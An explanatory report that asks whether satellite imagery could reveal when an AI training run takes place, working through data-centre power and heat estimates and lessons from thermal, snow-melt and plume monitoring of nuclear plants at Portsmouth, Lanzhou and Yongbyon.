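# Can satellites show when an AI training run takes place? Lessons from monitoring hidden nuclear activity

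## Training runs, waste heat and what satellites measure

A training run is the sustained computation that produces or improves an AI model. It often uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, in a data centre whose owner may not disclose what the machines are doing. Governments that agreed to limit such runs would want to know whether the other parties were complying. Satellites are an obvious place to start because governments can use them without anyone's permission. Arms-control analysts have long used satellites to observe nuclear plants that are closed to outsiders, and have inferred from heat, steam or melted snow that a plant was running and roughly when it started. It is less clear how far that reasoning applies to data centres.

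### Training and serving

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A recent model at the frontier of the field takes around 10^26 of them, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. If every person on Earth did one operation a second, the job would last about 400 million years. Companies shorten it by dividing the work among many chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). If C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips and r the rate that each chip sustains, the run lasts

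T = C / (N × r).

A plausible value of r for Nvidia's H100 chip is 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 16,000 H100s, the number Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, would need about six months to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would need about one month.

Electricity demand follows from the same count. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs take about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and losses. Each chip therefore adds roughly 1.75 kilowatts to the site's demand, which makes 28 megawatts (MW) for 16,000 chips and 175 MW for 100,000. The run uses about 120 gigawatt-hours in both cases. Because an operator can use fewer chips for longer or more chips for less time, an outsider who knows only the power or only the duration cannot work out the size of the run.

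Real runs fall in this range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, reported in 2025 that the largest runs drew more than 100 MW, that this power draw had been growing 2.2-fold a year, and that many runs lasted over 100 days. In separate work, Epoch AI judged that runs longer than about nine months are probably uneconomic, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods.

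Running a finished model to answer users takes much the same equipment as training one. This is usually called "inference", but "serving" avoids confusion with drawing a conclusion from evidence. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how training and serving differ as electrical loads. Training keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months, and its hour-by-hour demand resembles that of a steady industrial plant. Demand from serving rises and falls with user activity, in daily and weekly cycles.

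AI chips also run experiments, including trial runs, dead ends and models that nobody releases. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate split AI's power demand about equally between training, experiments and serving. Brookings, however, cites estimates that put serving alone at 80–90% of AI computing. By either estimate, most of the world's AI chips are being used for something other than a major training run at any given moment.

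### Why the electricity comes out as heat

Almost all the electricity a data centre draws leaves it as heat. The building can store little energy, and the light pulses that carry its output through fibre-optic cables remove only a negligible amount. An aluminium smelter, by contrast, stores a good part of its electricity in the metal it ships.

Some of it becomes heat before it reaches a chip. Engineers describe the overhead by a ratio called power usage effectiveness:

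PUE = energy used by the whole facility / energy used by the computing equipment.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by the power its IT equipment draws. Mughees and colleagues take 1.1 to 1.2 as a working range. At 1.2, a site that draws 100 MW passes about 83 MW to its computing equipment and uses the other 17 MW for cooling, distribution and backup supplies. Inside the racks, the power supplies lose another 4–6% and the voltage regulators beside the chips lose 8–12%, leaving about 71 MW for the processors, memory and network hardware. These losses affect where in the building the heat appears, but the site must still get rid of close to 100 MW in total.

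In a modern hall, liquid coolant runs through metal plates against the chips and passes their heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors through the cooling equipment. The process becomes observable at this last step. A physical effect outside a building that indicates activity inside it is called a signature, and a data centre's possible signatures include warm exhaust air, vapour plumes above cooling towers and warmed equipment. A cooling tower sheds much of its heat by evaporating water, and that share of the heat doesn't warm any surface that a satellite could measure. Where an operator generates its own power on site with gas turbines, the turbines add heat that doesn't come from the computers.

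Even a perfect measurement of the heat would show only how much power was used. It could not distinguish training from answering users, because both produce the same amount of heat per watt.

### Pictures made with sunlight

Optical imagery records reflected sunlight in visible colours and the near infrared, not heat. The detail an analyst can make out depends mainly on how much ground each pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, sets 50 centimetres as the coarsest resolution for identifying the main parts of a large site: the halls, the substations, the rows of backup generators and the cooling towers with their wide fans. The smaller fans of air-cooled chillers are distinct only in images finer than about 30 centimetres. Such images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars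 per square kilometre.

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels of 10 metres at best. A building site is visible at that resolution, but a fan is far too small to see. Sentinel-2 also has no thermal bands (Congressional Research Service, 2023), so its images cannot be used to measure surface temperature.

Optical imagery is most useful during construction, when it can be a better guide to progress than the developer's announcements. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and in August the steelwork was at best nearing completion, unless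 Khazna meant something else by its statement.

Visible-light imagery loses most of its value once a data centre's roof is on, because little changes on the outside after that. Parked cars show that staff are present, but staff would be there whether or not a training run was under way. An analyst can count the fans but can't tell from the image how fast they are spinning.

### Pictures made with heat

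Surfaces emit thermal infrared radiation day and night. At everyday temperatures, this radiation is strongest at wavelengths near 10 micrometres, and the American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites measure it in two bands close to that, at about 10.9 and 12 micrometres. To estimate surface temperature from this radiation, the US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the Landsat archive, combines the thermal bands with data on the humidity and temperature of the air between the ground and the satellite, and on emissivity, a measure of how readily a surface radiates. The USGS's *ECCOE Landsat Quarterly Calibration and Validation Report* lists these inputs. Bare metal radiates much less than concrete at the same temperature, so a wrong emissivity for a metal roof produces a wrong temperature.

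Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 metres on a side, so each one averages over a hectare. The files are resampled to 30 metres to match the optical bands, but this adds no detail. Suppose that 200 square metres of cooling equipment within a 100-metre pixel is 10 °C warmer than everything around it. The equipment fills 2% of the area, so the pixel reads only about 0.2 °C warmer. The instruments are consistent enough that a difference this small is worth looking for. *Satellite Underflight Utility for Thermal Sensor Harmonization* (2025) compared near-simultaneous images from the two satellites and found agreement to within 0.123 °C in one band and 0.066 °C in the other. However, ordinary sun and wind change the roof's temperature by far more than 0.2 °C.

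Commercial thermal satellites have much smaller pixels than Landsat. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, so about 800 of its pixels fit into one of Landsat's. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful features of data centres to be visible at that scale, but presents this as a subject for future research.

A verifier needs frequent images as well as adequate resolution. Landsat 8 and 9 each return to the same ground track every 16 days, eight days apart, according to the USGS's *Landsat 8-9 Operational Land Imager / Thermal Infrared Sensor Level-1, Collection 2* (2020). Together they have a revisit interval, or gap between passes, of eight days, so a 100-day run would coincide with twelve or thirteen regular passes. Satellites also fail occasionally. Landsat 9 went into a protective shutdown in October 2025, and USGS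 (2026) records five days without any images. Its successor, Landsat 10, is planned for 2031.

Cloud then removes some of the passes that remain. It hides the site in optical images and also blocks thermal infrared, so the sensor records the cold top of the cloud instead of the roof. Thin cloud and haze can be more misleading than solid overcast, because the site may still look visible while its apparent temperature is too low. Landsat's files mark pixels that are probably cloudy, which helps analysts discard bad readings but does not replace the missing observation. Monitoring therefore depends on the number of usable images, meaning those taken with little enough cloud, haze and wind to interpret. In a cloudy region, that may be half the number of passes or fewer.

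### Why arms control came to rely on satellites

Diplomats call a state's own satellites and other remote sensors "national technical means" when the state uses them to check a treaty without access to the other side's territory. These include radar and seismic stations, but states relied mostly on satellites to verify the first treaties limiting nuclear missiles.

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to verify arms control because they could not agree on another method. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) recounts that from 1946 to 1970 the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union usually replied that inspection was an excuse for espionage. Photography from orbit offered a way around this disagreement. The American CORONA satellites, which sent their film back to Earth in capsules, first succeeded in August 1960. By 1968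 analysts trusted the pictures enough to declare that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year.

The SALT I agreements of 1972, which capped missile launchers and missile defences, therefore provided for no inspections. Each side would rely on its own national technical means. Article V of the Interim Agreement, printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, forbade each side from interfering with the other's means or using "deliberate concealment measures" against them. The article exempted existing construction practices, so it would presumably have allowed a roof over computers.

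The negotiators were somewhat overconfident about what satellites could do. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, which draws on declassified papers, describes an officer of the agency that ran the satellites writing of the need to "temper the optimism" of the negotiators. Perry thought the weak point was ambiguity, because a government will find it hard to act when it is unsure what it has detected, and slow, small, inconspicuous changes are the hardest to be sure about.

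The arrangement was workable largely because of what it limited. Missile silos stand in the open, take a long time to build and do not move, so verification mainly meant finding and counting them. Later treaties set finer limits and needed more verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they added data exchanges, on-site inspections and even requirements to open roofs so that satellites could record the missiles beneath. Opening the roof of a data centre would reveal racks of servers, but not what they were computing.

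### Five questions

Proposals for AI treaties already contain a version of this difficulty. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs, which may take place in a data centre that everyone knows about and accepts. Getting from a building to a run means answering five questions:

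1. Does the site exist?
2. How large is it?
3. Is it running?
4. Since when has it been running?
5. Is the work training?

Optical imagery can often show whether a site exists if analysts know roughly where to look. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images and permits to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that finding an unknown site is always feasible, because a data hall can look like a warehouse.

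Analysts estimate a site's size by identifying and counting its equipment, especially for cooling and power. The count gives capacity, the most power the site could draw, but not utilisation, the share of that capacity in use on a particular day. A fully equipped hall may still be waiting for its chips. To show that a site is running, analysts need a signature of operation and some idea of how the same site looks when idle. To date the start, they need at least two usable images, one from before the change and one from after, and the true date may lie anywhere between them. Even a complete and accurate history of a site's heat would not show whether the power went into training a new model or answering the users of an old one.

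This report tests the thesis that each question needs evidence beyond the answer to the previous one. If so, an analyst who is 90% sure at each of the five steps, given the steps before it, is only 59% sure of the whole chain. The nuclear cases can show how reliable the middle steps are. Analysts already knew what each plant was for and had to judge whether it was running. In one case they used the temperature of a uranium enrichment plant's roof, and in another they used snow, ice and warm water around the reactors at Yongbyon in North Korea.

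## Reading a uranium enrichment plant from its roof temperature

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that proportion, usually to 3–5% for power stations and about 90% for bombs. In 1998 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed to negotiate a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT), which would end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. Some old enrichment plants would have to stay shut, and other governments would want to verify this. Zhang (2000), in *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*, expected some states to refuse intrusive inspections at sites where other military work went on, but thought they would accept satellite monitoring more readily. The talks stalled, but the proposal led researchers to test whether they could tell a running plant from an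 idle one by satellite.

### Why diffusion plants run hot

The plants in the study used gaseous diffusion. Compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers, and the molecules that contain uranium-235 get through slightly more easily because they are lighter. Each barrier raises the proportion of uranium-235 very little, so a plant uses thousands of stages, each with at least one compressor. Compressing the gas turns more than 90% of the electricity into heat.

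Engineers measure a plant's output in separative work units, which combine the amount of uranium with the degree of enrichment. Gaseous diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, according to *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001). The Portsmouth plant in southern Ohio could produce about 8.3 million units a year, which would require a steady 2,270 MW. Zhang quotes 2,260 MW for the plant at full capacity. Either figure is about thirteen times the 175 MW estimated earlier for a training run on 100,000 chips.

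Portsmouth spread this load over three buildings with roofs of 11 to 13 hectares each, or about 6 kilowatts for every square metre of roof. The halls also had to be hot because uranium hexafluoride condenses or freezes if it cools too far. Operators typically keep the process gas above 70 °C. The air below the ceiling was at 80 °C at the French plant at Tricastin. Bernstein adopted a more cautious 60 °C after talking to officials at Portsmouth. Most of the heat left through cooling towers, but the hot halls also warmed their roofs, which were large enough for a coarse thermal sensor to detect.

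### From a hot ceiling to a warm roof

To predict how warm the roof would get, Bernstein set the heat rising through it equal to the heat leaving its upper surface:

K × (T_int − T_roof) / Δx = C × (T_roof − T_air) + ε × σ × (T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴)

The left side is conduction from the ceiling, at temperature T_int, through a roof of thickness Δx = 0.1 metres and conductivity K = 0.5 watts per metre per degree. The first term on the right is the heat that still air carries off, with C = 10 watts per square metre per degree. The second is radiation, where ε is the roof's emissivity, assumed to be 0.9, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Temperatures in the radiation term are in kelvin.

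With a ceiling at 60 °C and outside air at 4 °C, the roof settles near 18 °C, or 14 °C above the air. At that temperature, conduction brings up 0.5 × 42 / 0.1 = 210 watts per square metre, while the air removes 10 × 14 = 140 watts and radiation about 66, for a total of 206. The heat gained and lost agree to within about 2%. With the same ceiling, the roof is 11 °C warmer than the air when the air is at 15 °C, but only 6 °C warmer when the air is at 35 °C, so the signal is weakest in summer.

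Roof temperature can indicate that a hall is hot, but it is a poor gauge of how much electricity the machines are using. The 210 watts escaping through each square metre of roof are about 3.5% of the 6 kilowatts that the plant used per square metre, so most of the heat leaves by other routes. The equation also has no term for the plant's power. If operators halved the load but kept the ceiling at 60 °C, the roof would stay just as warm. A roof twice as thick would settle near 12 °C instead of 18 °C under the same load.

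### Two images of Portsmouth

Bernstein, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, searched an archive of images from Landsat 5, an earlier satellite in the series described above. The archive held about 200 images of Portsmouth from 1988 to 1998. Bernstein rejected those with more than 20% cloud cover, no preview or corrupted data. That left 50 images, about five a year, and Bernstein analysed two of them in detail.

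One image dates from 16 February 1991, when the plant was enriching uranium to about 90%. The other dates from 12 March 1994, after the plant had switched to making fuel for power stations. Uranium passed through building 333, then building 330, and then building 326, which enriched it from about 5% to 90%. After the switch, most of building 326 was no longer needed, and plant records showed that operators had shut down 85–90% of its stages between the two dates. Bernstein could therefore check the images against a known change.

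The visible and near-infrared bands showed the outlines of the buildings. Inside each outline, Bernstein marked a central block of thirty pixels, converted the radiation from each pixel into a temperature, and took the average. Subtracting the average temperature of the whole scene from each block's average removed any error that affected the entire image equally, such as a uniform haze.

| | February 1991: roof | Above scene average | March 1994: roof | Above scene average |
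|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building 333 | 4.1 °C | 11.8 °C | 26.1 °C | 21.7 °C |
| Building 330 | 3.9 °C | 11.6 °C | 24.1 °C | 19.7 °C |
| Building 326 | 3.4 °C | 11.1 °C | 22.1 °C | 17.7 °C |
| Scene average | −7.7 °C | | 4.4 °C | |

All three roofs stand out clearly in both years. Building 326 was 0.6 °C cooler than building 333 in 1991 and 4.0 °C cooler in 1994, a change in the expected direction. But Bernstein did not accept this as proof that a satellite could detect the shutdown of a single building. Blurring between pixels could account for up to 2 °C of the gap, and a 5% change in one roof's emissivity could shift its reading by another 2 or 3 °C.

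The table gives another reason for caution. In 1994 building 330 was 2.0 °C cooler than building 333, although the plant still needed both. Building 326, with nearly all its stages off, was only another 2.0 °C cooler than building 330. The thirty pixels in each average are also less evidence than they seem, because the supplier had divided the sensor's 120-metre pixels into much smaller ones. Thirty of the smaller pixels cover less ground than two of the originals.

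The reading for building 326 also weakens the simpler claim that a hot roof means a running plant. With 85–90% of its stages shut, the building was still 17.7 °C warmer than its surroundings. An analyst who took 10 °C as the sign of operation would have counted this mostly idle building as running, which is close to a false positive. Some of the warmth may have come from the remaining stages or from heaters, and some came from the sun. Bernstein acknowledges that neither image shows a building with nothing running inside, and that even a completely idle one would be much warmer than its surroundings by day. The sun heats a hollow building more than the soil around it because soil conducts the heat downwards.

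### Wind, sun, roofing and pixel size

Wind can cool the roof as much as the plant warms it. Bernstein estimated that a steady wind of 6.7 metres a second lowers the roof temperature by about 15 °C, slightly more than the 14 °C rise in the worked example. Wind was blowing the cooling towers' steam north-east in the 1991 image, while the air was calm in 1994, and this probably explains much of the difference in contrast between the years. Wind is unlikely to cool every roof equally, so subtracting one building's temperature from another's does not remove its effect. Bernstein recommended using the steam to identify images taken in windy conditions and discarding them.

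Sunlight has the opposite effect. Landsat passed over at about 9:45 in the morning, when the sun could already add 10–15 °C to the roof temperature, which on a hot day would be about twice the plant's own contribution. For March 1994, Bernstein's model predicts a roof temperature of 18 °C from internal heat alone, and 23 °C if the roof also absorbed a quarter of the sunlight falling on it. The measured roofs were between 22 and 26 °C, but nobody had measured how much sunlight they absorbed, and Bernstein calls the agreement fortuitous. Night images would avoid this problem, but analysts would also need a daytime image from about the same date to locate the buildings.

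Emissivity is harder to deal with from a distance. A 1% error changes the calculated temperature by a little under 1 °C, so new roofing could look like a change in operations. Bernstein wanted inspectors to measure each roof's emissivity at the start and recheck it occasionally, so a method intended to reduce inspections would still need a few.

Pixel size matters most at the edges of a building, where one pixel mixes warm roof with cold ground. At 120 metres per pixel, each Portsmouth building covered only eight or nine pixels. The mixing and the supplier's smoothing together lowered the roof readings by about 2 °C, and Bernstein expected the largest error at building 326, the narrowest. Comparing the two years would not cancel this error, because mixing lowers the reading more when the temperature difference between roof and ground is larger, and that difference was much larger in 1994.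 Thermal pixels are coarse because the radiation has about twenty times the wavelength of visible light, so, as Zhang explains, a thermal camera needs an aperture twenty times as wide to capture the same detail from the same height.

### Plumes and warm water

*Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) covers diffusion plants as well as reactors. Besides hot roofs, it considers vapour from cooling towers and warm water in rivers and lakes, which carry away most of a plant's heat. Vapour and warm water have a stronger physical basis as signatures than a warm roof because, as Zhang points out, a diffusion plant cannot run without either cooling towers or a body of water to take its heat.

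In a wet cooling tower, evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, while warming it by 10 °C absorbs only 0.042. The air leaves the tower saturated with moisture, meets cooler air and forms a white plume of droplets. Zhang expected the plume from large natural-draught towers always to be visible from above at the tower's mouth. A declassified photograph from an American Corona satellite supports this. Taken on 15 September 1971 at a resolution of about 1.8 metres, it clearly shows plumes over the towers of two plutonium reactors at Tomsk-7 in Siberia. The reactors ran at average thermal powers of about 1,200 and 1,900 MW. At Portsmouth, where fans drove the air through the towers, the plumes were visible even in Landsat's visible-light images, which have 30-metre pixels.

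Other kinds of plume are less dependable. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (2026) reports plumes above the stacks of a gas-fired steam plant on 11 November 2024, but notes that such exhaust, unlike vapour from reactor cooling towers, may not be visible in warm weather. An analyst who sees no exhaust from such a stack in July therefore can't conclude that the plant is idle.

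A plume can also give some information about power. In *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*, Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues calculated the heat output of a twelve-cell tower from more than 200 measurements of its plume's volume. They used several fixed cameras, weather data and the tower's operating conditions. An outside analyst might get the weather data but would rarely know the operating conditions, and a satellite passing overhead provides fewer views of the plume.

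Thermal sensors can also detect plumes if they are large enough. Zhang expresses the threshold as the area of a pixel multiplied by the smallest temperature difference the sensor can register. For Landsat 5, this is 7,000 to 14,000 square metre-degrees. Each cooling tower at the British diffusion plant at Capenhurst had an opening of about 80 square metres and a plume about 10 °C warmer than the air, which gives 800. Five towers in one pixel would give 4,000, which is still below the threshold. If the plumes spread to four times the area of the openings, the total would reach 16,000 and the sensor should register them.

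Warm water is easier to detect because it spreads out. A cooling pond needs roughly two to eight square kilometres of surface to get rid of 1,000 MW of heat, a large target even for Landsat 5. At Chernobyl, the warm water covered more than ten square kilometres when the reactors were running. Landsat images taken after the 1986 accident showed that the flow had stopped, which meant that all four reactors were shut down.

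Warm water does not show what a reactor is for. At Mayak in the Urals, analysts found that a plume in Lake Kyzyltash was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake in August 1987. In May 1993 the plume was larger and the difference reached 15 °C, although the site's last military plutonium reactor had closed in 1990. The heat presumably came from reactors there that made other isotopes.

### Smaller plants and centrifuges

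The method becomes much less reliable below the scale of Portsmouth. Zhang estimates that China's diffusion plant at Lanzhou used about 86 MW at maximum capacity, which is within the range of large AI training runs. Its main building was about 600 metres long but only 60 metres wide, half the width of a Landsat 5 thermal pixel. Zhang found no clear sign of a warm roof in a thermal image from 3 February 1989, either because the plant was idle or because the signal was too weak.

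Later evidence makes the second explanation more likely. Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, concludes that Lanzhou went on making low-enriched uranium until it closed on 31 December 2000. Unless the plant had stopped temporarily when the image was taken, the image was a false negative, showing no activity at a running plant. The building's narrowness does not fully explain the miss, because by Bernstein's equation a roof that filled only half of each pixel should still have appeared several degrees warmer than its surroundings on a cold, calm day. Wind, thicker insulation or a cooler hall could have hidden the heat, but a single image would not show which.

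A test in the United States had a similar result. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace obtained the operating record of a 60 MW research reactor at Brookhaven, near New York, and compared Landsat images from one day when it was running and one when it was shut down. Even though the analysts knew which day was which, they found no convincing sign of heat in the thermal band when the reactor was running.

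The method did give a positive reading at China's other diffusion plant, near Jinkouhe in Sichuan. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant is hot!* (2015), Catherine Dill found two long halls warmer than their surroundings in a Landsat 8 image. Dill took this as support for local press reports that the plant was still running, and Zhang also listed it as operating in 2017. But Dill had not calculated the halls' temperature, and without an image of the same halls idle, it is hard to tell how much of the warmth came from the sun.

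Centrifuge plants, which have largely replaced diffusion plants, spin the gas instead of forcing it through barriers. Bernstein estimates that they use about a tenth of the energy and have about a tenth of the roof area for the same output. Power per square metre would then be about the same, so Bernstein considers size the main obstacle to detection. A centrifuge plant would fill at most one thermal pixel of Landsat 5 or about four of Landsat 7, but Bernstein's rule of thumb for detecting a running plant was ten pixels.

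Zhang adds that centrifuge plants are small and use too little energy to need cooling towers, so they also lack plumes. To detect the warmth of their roofs, a sensor would need 20-metre pixels and an accuracy of 0.1 °C. HotSat-2's 3.5-metre pixels are easily small enough, but sun and wind would still mask a difference as small as 0.1 °C.

Analysts have still tried to monitor North Korea's centrifuge plant at Yongbyon by satellite. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017) reported extra warmth at the plant without establishing whether it came from running centrifuges or from maintenance. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) describes enrichment as much harder to follow by satellite than the country's reactors.

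*Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, then examined Landsat 8 and 9 images from each month between January 2022 and March 2024. It found a strong thermal pattern in twelve months and a weak pattern or none in fourteen, although a United Nations panel judged that the plant ran continuously for nearly all of that period.

All eight readings from December to February were weak, while four of the five from June to August were strong. Heat escaping from inside would produce the opposite pattern, because a heated roof contrasts most with cold air. Sunshine on dark roofs is a likelier cause, and CSIS warns about that effect. Some of the strong readings may therefore have matched the plant's known status only because the plant was always running.

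### What the researchers thought satellites could verify

In *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants* (2000), Zhang and von Hippel concluded that visible or thermal images could settle whether a large diffusion plant was running "in the absence of significant concealment efforts". They thought the images could increase confidence in a government's declaration that a plant was shut. Zhang, writing alone, also thought that frequent one-metre images could help confirm that a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, had closed. Such a plant has no obvious heat signature, but analysts could watch for the trucks and railcars that serve it.

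Bernstein was more cautious. He thought thermal images taken in clear weather could, for most of the year, very likely show that a large diffusion plant was running. They might also reveal the shutdown of a whole building, but not a rearrangement of stages inside one. Because operators could also disguise the heat, he rejected thermal imagery as a stand-alone check and proposed using it to prompt or prepare for inspections. He thought five clear images a year would be enough, since a major change at a diffusion plant takes months.

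Zhang's account of the work uses the same two Landsat images of Portsmouth that Bernstein analysed, so the two sets of conclusions do not independently confirm each other. The plumes in those images still strengthen the case that the plant was running, because they come from the main flow of heat and interpreting them does not require assumptions about the roof.

Zhang expected satellites to be less useful for plants that a treaty allowed to keep running, because production for weapons and for other purposes could look alike. Portsmouth fits this expectation. Its roofs were hot both in 1991, when it was making 90% enriched uranium, and in 1994, when it was making fuel for power stations. The only possible trace of the switch was the uncertain 4 °C at building 326, and even that existed only because the plant did its final enrichment in a separate building. A data centre can switch from training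 to serving on the same chips in the same hall, so it may not leave even that trace.

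## Dating reactor operation at Yongbyon from snow, ice and warm water

North Korea's main nuclear complex is at Yongbyon, beside the Kuryong River. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, have had no access to it since April 2009, so the agency and a small group of outside analysts monitor it using satellite images.

This section covers two reactors at Yongbyon. The older one, called the 5 MWe reactor after its electrical output, makes plutonium and releases about 25 MW of heat at full power. The newer one is a light-water reactor designed to produce 100 MW of heat. Used fuel from the 5 MWe reactor goes to the Radiochemical Laboratory, the site's reprocessing plant. Yongbyon is closer in scale to AI computing than Portsmouth was, since a training run on 16,000 chips would draw about 25 MW. But the reactors release most of their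 waste heat into a river through a few pipes, which makes the heat much easier to find.

### Warm water and river ice

Both reactors take in river water, warm it in heat exchangers and return it downstream. A large outflow disturbs the surface enough to show in optical images. Janes' *North Korea appears to have restarted nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, says IAEA* describes how the IAEA dated a restart of the 5 MWe reactor this way. The agency had seen no sign of operation since early December 2018, then saw cooling water from early July 2021.

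Flowing water shows only that the cooling pumps are on, and they can run while the reactor is off. Lewis and Schmerler, in *North Korea’s ELWR Now Appears Operating*, list discharges from the light-water reactor in July, September and October 2022, about a year before they think it started. 38 North's *Growing Activity at North Korea’s Experimental Light Water Reactor* (2023) records another on 3 March 2023. These were probably tests of the cooling system before the reactor was producing heat.

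To show that a reactor is producing heat, analysts need evidence that the water it discharges is warm. *Assessing Yongbyon Reactor Operations Using Landsat Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery* (Ha, Jeong and Koh, 2024) tests whether Landsat can provide this evidence by comparing river temperatures near the light-water reactor's intake and outflow in five spring images. The river was 2.2 to 2.8 °C warmer near the outflow than near the intake on the two days with discharge, and 0.5 to 1.4 °C warmer on the three days without.

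The two groups do not overlap, but the team's best method measures each temperature only to within about 1.1 °C, so the difference could be off by up to about 2.2 °C. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors from the air above the river would affect both points alike and partly cancel. Even so, five images are too few to set a threshold.

In winter, an ordinary camera can show the same temperature difference, because slightly warmed water stays dark and open while the river around it turns white. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* describes a semicircle of open water at the 5 MWe reactor's discharge pipe on 27 January 2022, up to 3 °C warmer than the frozen river. Eight days later the opening had not changed, although the weather was 3.5 °C colder, which suggests a steady supply of heat. Cold air also turns the vapour above warm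 water into visible steam. In summer there is no ice to melt and the discharge would rarely steam, so an analyst would have to rely on the flow itself or on thermal images.

Warm patches can also be misleading in winter, when the river runs low and exposes rocks and sand that warm up in the sun. CSIS found a concentrated warm patch just south of the reactors on 11 January 2022 and attributed it to the riverbed.

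### Snow on the roofs

Two centimetres of fresh snow weigh about 2 kilograms per square metre, and melting them takes roughly 0.67 megajoules per square metre. A roof that leaks 50 watts of heat per square metre can melt that snow in under four hours if none of the heat escapes to the air. Sunshine can melt it in under an hour if the roof absorbs 200 watts per square metre. A bare roof is therefore good evidence of heat inside only if the image was taken soon after the snowfall, before the sun could have melted the snow.

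38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Center* describes a satellite image taken on 1 February 2022, after snow fell overnight on a site that had been clear the day before. Most of the snow was gone a day later. In the image, snow had melted from the southern roof of the 5 MWe reactor and from several support buildings, while many other roofs were still white. Buildings in North Korea often have little or no heating, so a bare roof among white ones usually means there is machinery or some process inside that has to stay warm. The discharge pipe and the ice-free water beside it also suggested that the reactor was operating.

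38 North also cautions that wind can blow a roof clear, extreme cold can delay melting, and good insulation can keep snow in place over a working plant.

The centrifuge halls have been the hardest to assess. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facilities* describes an image from 19 December 2018 in which both halls had bare roofs. The snowfall had been light, so the sun, rather than heat from the halls, might have removed it. Two patches of what looked like frozen vapour near the cooling units made operation more likely, but the centrifuges could have been spinning without any uranium in them. The reactors were easier to assess that day. Snow covered most of their roofs, the river had largely frozen, and no warm water was flowing, which fits the shutdown that the IAEA dated to early that month.

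In the February 2022 image, snow covered the roofs of the centrifuge halls, but 38 North still thought enrichment was continuing. It reasoned that operators control the halls' temperature too tightly for much heat to escape, so it relied instead on melting over the control room and the stations that feed in uranium gas. On 31 January 2025, snow was melting on one hall but not the other. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* concluded that the second hall was either idle or better insulated. Since centrifuges may be running under either a bare roof or a snow-covered one, snow cover is weak evidence of whether they are operating.

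Analysts also disagreed about whether the centrifuge plant was running that same winter. Beyond Parallel attributed the melting there in early 2022 to sunshine on dark, sheltered roofs, and thought people were using the buildings but not necessarily running the plant. The United Nations panel judged that the plant ran almost continuously from January 2022. If the panel was right, Beyond Parallel had a sound explanation for the melting but the wrong impression of whether the plant was running.

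### Smoke from the steam plant

A coal-burning plant supplies the Radiochemical Laboratory with steam, and its smoke can be visible in any season. Reprocessing needs steam, but so do waste treatment and maintenance. The IAEA distinguishes these activities mainly by how long the plant runs. In 2018 it ran only from late April to early May, which the agency judged too short a time to reprocess a complete reactor core, according to Arab News. In 2021 it ran for five months, which suggested that a full batch of fuel was reprocessed, Dawn reported. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) interprets intermittent operation between late June and late August 2023 as waste treatment or maintenance.

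The duration of activity can show what work was under way only after the fact. 38 North saw smoke on 30 and 31 January 2025, none on 9 February, and smoke again on 22 February. It judged that the intermittent smoke did not indicate that reprocessing had begun, though it might mean preparation. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) reports that the IAEA later placed the start of a reprocessing campaign in late January. An analyst looking at the February images could not have known that the work would go on for months.

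The end of that campaign is less certain than its beginning. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) says the smoke stopped sometime after June, but the imagery was too irregular to give a date. The IAEA saw signs of reprocessing until September. Both may be right, because the IAEA also uses other evidence, such as chemical deliveries.

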